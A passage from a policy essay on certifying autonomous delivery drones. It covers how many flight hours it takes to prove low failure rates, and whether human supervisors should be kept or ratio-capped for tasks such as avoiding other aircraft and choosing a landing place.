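It is hard to prove that the automation is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen less than once per million flight hours, a company needs about three million flight hours without one. At Zipline's 3,000 deliveries a day, with half an hour per flight, that would take five and a half years, and a major software update during that time would weaken the evidence. Certification therefore also has to rely on design analysis, component tests and simulation. Avoiding other aircraft may be the hardest function to certify, and Ryan reports that GAO has found gaps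 in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will avoid each other.

Opponents can reply that a person may catch a failure that no engineer foresaw, which is the best reason to keep a supervisor. The tests with newly invented faults would show how strong that reason is. If supervisors rescue many of the drones that the software would otherwise lose to unfamiliar faults, removing them would be a mistake. If they rescue hardly any, or lose as many aircraft through mistaken interventions as they save, certified automation is the better policy, provided that injured people can get compensation from the company without proving fault.

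Regulators could set different policies for different tasks. They could leave avoiding nearby aircraft to certified software, because no supervisor can respond within a few seconds. For tasks that leave more time, such as choosing a landing place, they could base the ratio on demonstrated performance and set a low cap on it for any company without enough test results. Each approval should list the emergencies that the supervisor isn't expected to catch, so that nobody can later blame the supervisor for missing one.
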